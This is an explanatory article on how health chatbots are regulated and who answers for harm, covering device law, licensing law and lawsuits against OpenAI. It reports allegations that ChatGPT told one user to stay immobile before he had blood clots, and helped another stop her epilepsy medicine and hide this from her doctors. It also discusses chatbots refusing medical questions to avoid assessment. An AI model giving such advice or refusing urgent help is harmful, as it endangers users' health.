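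One proposal is for the developer to start by exploring what the model can do, then work out which uses follow from those abilities, which hazards come with each use, and which risks will remain at scale. The developer defines the intended use from the results and revises it as people find new uses. For a general chatbot, the developer could take a random sample of real health messages and record how often the model questions users, diagnoses, triages or recommends treatment. If the model regularly tells people whether to go to hospital, the safety case has to cover triage, even if the terms of service exclude it.

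*Mental Health Innovation Is Scaling Faster Than Accountability* argues on ethical grounds that what a product does should count at least as much as its marketing in deciding who owes which safety duties. Some products assess symptoms and offer guidance, much like triage, while their makers market them as consumer software. The article doesn't conclude that every such product is a medical device.

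This approach could cover almost anything that influences whether people see a doctor, including search engines, health magazines and friends, none of which are asked for a safety case. The best limit is probably to include only systems that respond to one person's symptoms with a judgement about that person. That would include a chatbot that asks about a headache and then recommends staying at home, but not a page listing the causes of headaches. Some cases would still be borderline, such as OpenAI's approved reply to the dizzy user.

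Developers also cannot test everything a general model might do. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that judging a model's general abilities could require evaluating an unlimited number of user experiences. Developers can still prioritize common complaints and the most dangerous conditions, which account for much of the potential harm, and sample real messages to find out which uses matter most. For rare diseases and unusual requests, the safety case could rely on a more cautious control, such as referring the person to a clinician, and include tests of whether the model does this.

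Developers might avoid the cost of an assessment by making their chatbots refuse medical questions again. An assessment based on behaviour should therefore also cover refusals, so that a chatbot that refuses to answer someone with a sudden, agonising headache fails the same emergency test as one that recommends rest.

The proposal to work backwards also leaves a gap in responsibility. Onitiu and colleagues wrote it for companies that adapt a model for medicine, and those companies often build on a general model whose training they can't inspect. A small firm that builds a symptom checker on another company's model can test its own product, but it may not know why the model fails or when the supplier will change it. To keep its safety case valid, the firm would need the supplier to provide technical information, notice of updates, and access to the old version until the firm had tested the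 new one.

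## Who regulates these systems, and who answers for harm?

Device law can require a company to produce safety evidence, but a chatbot generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. OpenAI says its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot can therefore tell someone they probably have a migraine even though no regulator has checked how often it is wrong. People who are harmed can sue, and several of them or their families did so in 2026.

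### One reply from three products

Suppose someone writes, "I've had a bad headache since this morning", and a program answers, "This is most likely a migraine. You can look after it at home today." The reply contains a diagnosis and triage advice, but the words alone don't determine whether the program is a medical device.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Two exemptions could apply to these chatbots. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the first, for wellness, covers software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition. A daily reminder to drink water would qualify, but a reply suggesting that the user has migraine would not.

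Congress created the second exemption in 2016 for software that supports clinical decisions, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Its four criteria, in outline, require that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information, supports a clinician's decision instead of driving it, and lets the clinician see the reasons for its advice. The exemption doesn't apply to software that advises patients, because they aren't clinicians. The CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". This makes sense because most patients, unlike doctors, can't check the program's reasoning.

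Even a version for doctors might not qualify. The FDA says a clinician may be unable to review a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical. Telling a migraine from a brain bleed seems to be such a decision, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained which decisions count.

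Since neither exemption applies, whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation and Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also start from the maker's intended purpose, as shown in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. The FDA can also consider advertising and the circumstances of sale. The table applies these tests to three imaginary products that give the same reply.

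| Product | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold to patients for diagnosing headaches | A device | A device |
| A tool sold to doctors for diagnosing headaches | A device unless it meets all four criteria | Probably a device, because its purpose is diagnosis |
| A general chatbot sold as a source of information | Depends on what the FDA accepts as evidence of intent | Probably not a device if the regulator accepts the stated purpose |

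The patient with the headache faces the same danger from all three.

A company's advertising can conflict with its disclaimer. OpenAI has promoted GPT-5.5 Instant as better at recognising urgent cases, and a regulator could cite this as evidence that the company intends the model to do triage. OpenAI could reply that any responsible information service would tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. That is a good defence of emergency warnings but a weaker defence of advice to stay at home, because such advice requires judging that the person is not in danger.

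### What regulators have done so far

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions, as Gonzalez and Newberger describe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but neither guidance document specifically mentions AI. Covington adds that the decision-support guidance covers only software for health professionals. The guidance therefore gave little help with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched the same month and which soon became the best-known product of its kind.

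The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size. People can still comment at any time. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes its recommendations as nonbinding, so a court could interpret the statute differently from the agency.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee is considering whether mental health tools based on generative AI need review before they go on sale, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An answer would help the makers of therapy chatbots, but it might not settle the status of a general chatbot that discusses both depression and headaches.

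The EU has postponed the AI Act's additional duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, a company that keeps its chatbot outside medical device law avoids the main European requirement to prove that its medical advice is safe.

### Laws about who may practise medicine

Licensing laws apply to the people who do clinical work. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or claim to do so. A newer provision, section 4999.9, took effect in January 2026 and deals directly with AI. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the suits against OpenAI, quotes its main rules:

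- The state can enforce existing bans on words, letters or phrases that imply a health licence against companies that develop or deploy AI.
- An AI system's advertising and functions must not imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice.

These rules protect people from false credentials. They would most obviously apply to a chatbot that called itself "Dr", and are harder to apply to the migraine reply, which claims no qualification. They don't require a disclaimer, and a chatbot could comply with them and still misdiagnose its users.

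According to ArentFox Schiff, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May under the state's medical practice law, alleging that the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. The state can check a claimed licence against its register without having to decide whether the medical advice was any good.

Section 2052 could apply much more broadly. If diagnosing one person's symptoms counts as practising medicine, the migraine reply might break the law whatever the chatbot called itself. Software can't hold a medical licence, so the argument against OpenAI is that the company practises medicine through ChatGPT. No court has settled this question. A court that accepted the argument would have to explain why a friend who says "that sounds like a migraine" isn't also practising medicine.

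California exempts some practitioners from licensing rules if they disclose that they have no licence. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI doesn't qualify, partly because it didn't disclose this about GPT-4o. The exemption also excludes anyone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug, or who wilfully diagnoses and treats someone in a way that risks serious harm. If a court applied these conditions to chatbots, a disclaimer would help a company legally even if users ignored it, but it wouldn't excuse dangerous advice.

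Therapy raises the same problem. California's definition of psychotherapy includes using psychological methods to help someone change unhelpful feelings, attitudes or behaviour. Tech Justice Law argue that ChatGPT's open-ended questions and expressions of empathy fit this definition. Many conversations with a kind colleague would fit it too, so a court would probably need a narrower test. Other states are passing their own laws. ArentFox Schiff cite new statutes in Delaware and Tennessee, and advise healthcare providers to check whether their AI tools diagnose, recommend treatment or write personalised health plans.

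### The Florida man with a pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in July 2026. He alleges that both his use of GPT-4o and its answers changed gradually.

Winters's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say he began asking ChatGPT general questions in June 2024. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about the results of a prostate test. ChatGPT interpreted them, asked whether they were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. It later diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.

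Winters alleges that ChatGPT then told him to rest in a recliner and move as little as possible. It allegedly said his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had had at least eight to ten more. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something dangerous". Soon afterwards, on 13 July 2025, blood clots blocked arteries in both his lungs and nearly killed him. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

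Winters also says that ChatGPT's advice to see a professional became rarer as the conversations went on. Researchers can't confirm or rule this out from the large counts of disclaimers and referrals, because those counts cover only first answers. They would have to count disclaimers and referrals over months of use by the same person.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and could keep useful tools from people. Winters doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of his injury. For most of his claims, he has to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in it.

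The table sets out his main claims. The difficulties in the last column are possible lines of defence, and OpenAI may choose others.

| Claim | What Winters has to show | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design was defective, and the defect was a substantial factor in his injury | Product law developed around physical goods, and his complaint is about advice |
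| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of the danger, and an adequate warning would have helped him avoid it | ChatGPT displayed a warning about mistakes, and early answers told him to see a professional |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed him reasonable care, didn't take it, and so contributed to his injury | The court has to decide what a careful company would have done in 2024 and 2025 |
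| Breach of licensing law | OpenAI broke a law meant to protect people like him from this kind of harm, and the breach caused his injury | California's AI provision took effect almost six months after his embolism |
| Careless supervision by Altman | Altman personally took over safety duties, neglected them and so increased the risk | The evidence is mostly inside OpenAI |

He is also suing for unfair business practices and invasion of privacy. The privacy claim is the most unusual because it treats influence over his medical decisions as an intrusion into his mind.

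The licensing claim could help the plaintiff a great deal. Under California's evidence law, proving all its elements creates a presumption that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it took due care. The claim probably depends on section 2052, the older ban on unlicensed practice, and not on the newer AI provision, because the older ban was already in force in 2025.

Winters argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. He says the company could end conversations automatically and did so for copyright requests, but not during medical emergencies. This might show that OpenAI could have stopped the conversation, but not that its system could have recognised the emergency, which is much harder than spotting a request for song lyrics.

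In May 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%. ArentFox Schiff sees this as a further problem for the company, arguing that it underscores how little comparable protection GPT-4o had. But a later improvement doesn't prove that the earlier model was unreasonable when OpenAI released it. An internal warning that the company had ignored would be stronger evidence.

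Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Winters, who had dizzy spells, might have rested anyway, and he had already seen several doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. He also says his relatives urged him to get medical care. OpenAI could argue that he rejected good advice, and his lawyers could respond that he did so because of ChatGPT. The conversation logs should record what ChatGPT told him and when. Courts usually have less evidence than that when a patient and a doctor remember an appointment differently.

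### What the court could order

Winters is seeking damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment and end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. OpenAI would also have to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors found them safe.

The first two measures could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect, because recommending nothing was riskier than any model's advice in Wu and colleagues' test. Ending a conversation during a heart attack would help only if the last message told the user to call an ambulance, and even then the user might need to ask what to do while waiting. An audit avoids this harm because it can test for both bad advice and harmful refusals.

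The suit also shows that courts work more slowly than AI companies. ARY News reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, seven months after the embolism and five months before Winters sued. He also asks for the model to be destroyed, but that would do little to protect people who use its successors.

### The Seattle woman and other suits

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and Altman in the same city. Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026). She allegedly cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, but no court has tested whether this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

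The family's lawyers say the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so the finding alone doesn't establish that stopping hers caused her death. Her parents would need to show that ChatGPT's help was a substantial factor in her stopping the drug, and that stopping was a substantial factor in her death. If she had already decided to stop, OpenAI could argue that she would have done so anyway. Her parents could answer that a detailed schedule made a dangerous plan seem safe.

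ChatGPT allegedly gave her active help with a treatment change, whereas in Winters's case it allegedly missed an emergency. Her parents argue that designing the schedule was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That is easier to argue about a schedule than about a list of possible causes of dizziness, because doctors write such schedules for individual patients.

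In a suit filed in May, the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an accidental overdose, alleges that ChatGPT gave him personal advice on drug doses and combinations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes their claim that this advice "ran contrary to OpenAI’s own safety metrics". If they can prove this, they could use OpenAI's own standard to show what a careful developer would have done. An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the company was continuously working to improve ChatGPT's safety.

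The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and they list dangerous medical advice among the harms. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

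To win a deception claim, a state generally has to show that OpenAI's statements or practices were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It doesn't have to trace one person's injury to one reply, which is the hardest part of the private suits, though common-law claims may still require proof of harm. But a general assurance of safety is harder to disprove than a published error rate.

Courts have little precedent to follow. ArentFox Schiff says Winters's suit may be the first to test whether product liability and licensing law can apply to a chatbot's design. The court has grouped it with other suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In an earlier case, over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a judge rejected the company's free-speech defence at an early stage. The company and Google reportedly settled with five families in January, leaving the main legal questions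 unresolved.

Responsibility is easier to assign when a doctor uses the chatbot. ArentFox Schiff warn that clinicians who approve AI assessments without using their own judgement could be liable for negligence, and that hospitals take on a duty to supervise the tools they authorise. When someone uses the chatbot at home, no clinician or hospital is involved, so the dispute is between the user and the developer.

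### Four ways to assign responsibility

A regulator could apply device law based on what a system does, not what its maker calls it. All three products that gave the migraine reply would then need evidence that their advice was safe. Makers would no longer gain by writing a disclaimer, and the rule would match how people use chatbots. Weissman and colleagues' experiment also supports this approach, since the models they tested gave device-like advice even after being told not to.

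The main objection to requiring approval is that a general chatbot has too many functions to approve one by one, so a regulator would probably have to begin with advice about individual symptoms. It would also have to penalise harmful refusals, or companies might stop their chatbots from answering medical questions. Smaller developers would have more trouble paying for the required studies than OpenAI or Google.

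A licensing board could treat an AI model as a practitioner by examining it, allowing it to handle certain problems and suspending it after serious mistakes. This appeals to people who think anything doing a doctor's work should meet a doctor's standards. It would also give patients somewhere to complain.

However, examinations are a better test of people than of models. A doctor who passes a written exam has also spent years seeing patients under supervision, while the models tested in CRAFT-MD diagnosed less accurately in conversation than from written cases. Suspension also works differently, because a suspended doctor loses their income while a company can replace a suspended model with a new version within weeks. The licence would therefore have to apply to the company and cover each major update, which would make it much like device approval.

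Under a **liability** approach, companies could release what they like, and courts would make them pay for the harm they cause. Officials would not have to define a medical chatbot in advance, and a company that expects to pay for missed emergencies has a reason to prevent them. Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents that outside researchers would not see.

Liability works best when the victim knows what went wrong and can prove it. Winters survived and has a record of his conversations. If someone dies at home after bad advice, their relatives may never think to look at the chat. Small harms, such as a week's delay in treating an infection, are rarely worth a lawsuit even if they affect thousands of people. Liability can also encourage companies to protect themselves by lengthening their warnings or sending everyone to hospital.

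One option is to keep general chatbots outside device law. This is consistent with the FDA commissioner's wish to cut unnecessary regulation and OpenAI's warning about blocking access to useful tools. The best argument for it is that many people would otherwise have no one to ask. Approval could also take longer than a model stays on the market, leaving patients with older and worse advice. Consumer-protection law would still apply to false claims.

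This position rests on the assumption that the benefits outweigh the harms, but it doesn't require anyone to measure either. A company could make the case more convincing by publishing its miss rates and letting outsiders check them, but this approach wouldn't require it to.

A country could combine some of these approaches, though they can interfere with one another. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Most devices reach the market by easier routes that don't give manufacturers the same protection. If Congress created a new route for chatbots, it would have to decide whether someone like Winters could still sue after the FDA approved the product.
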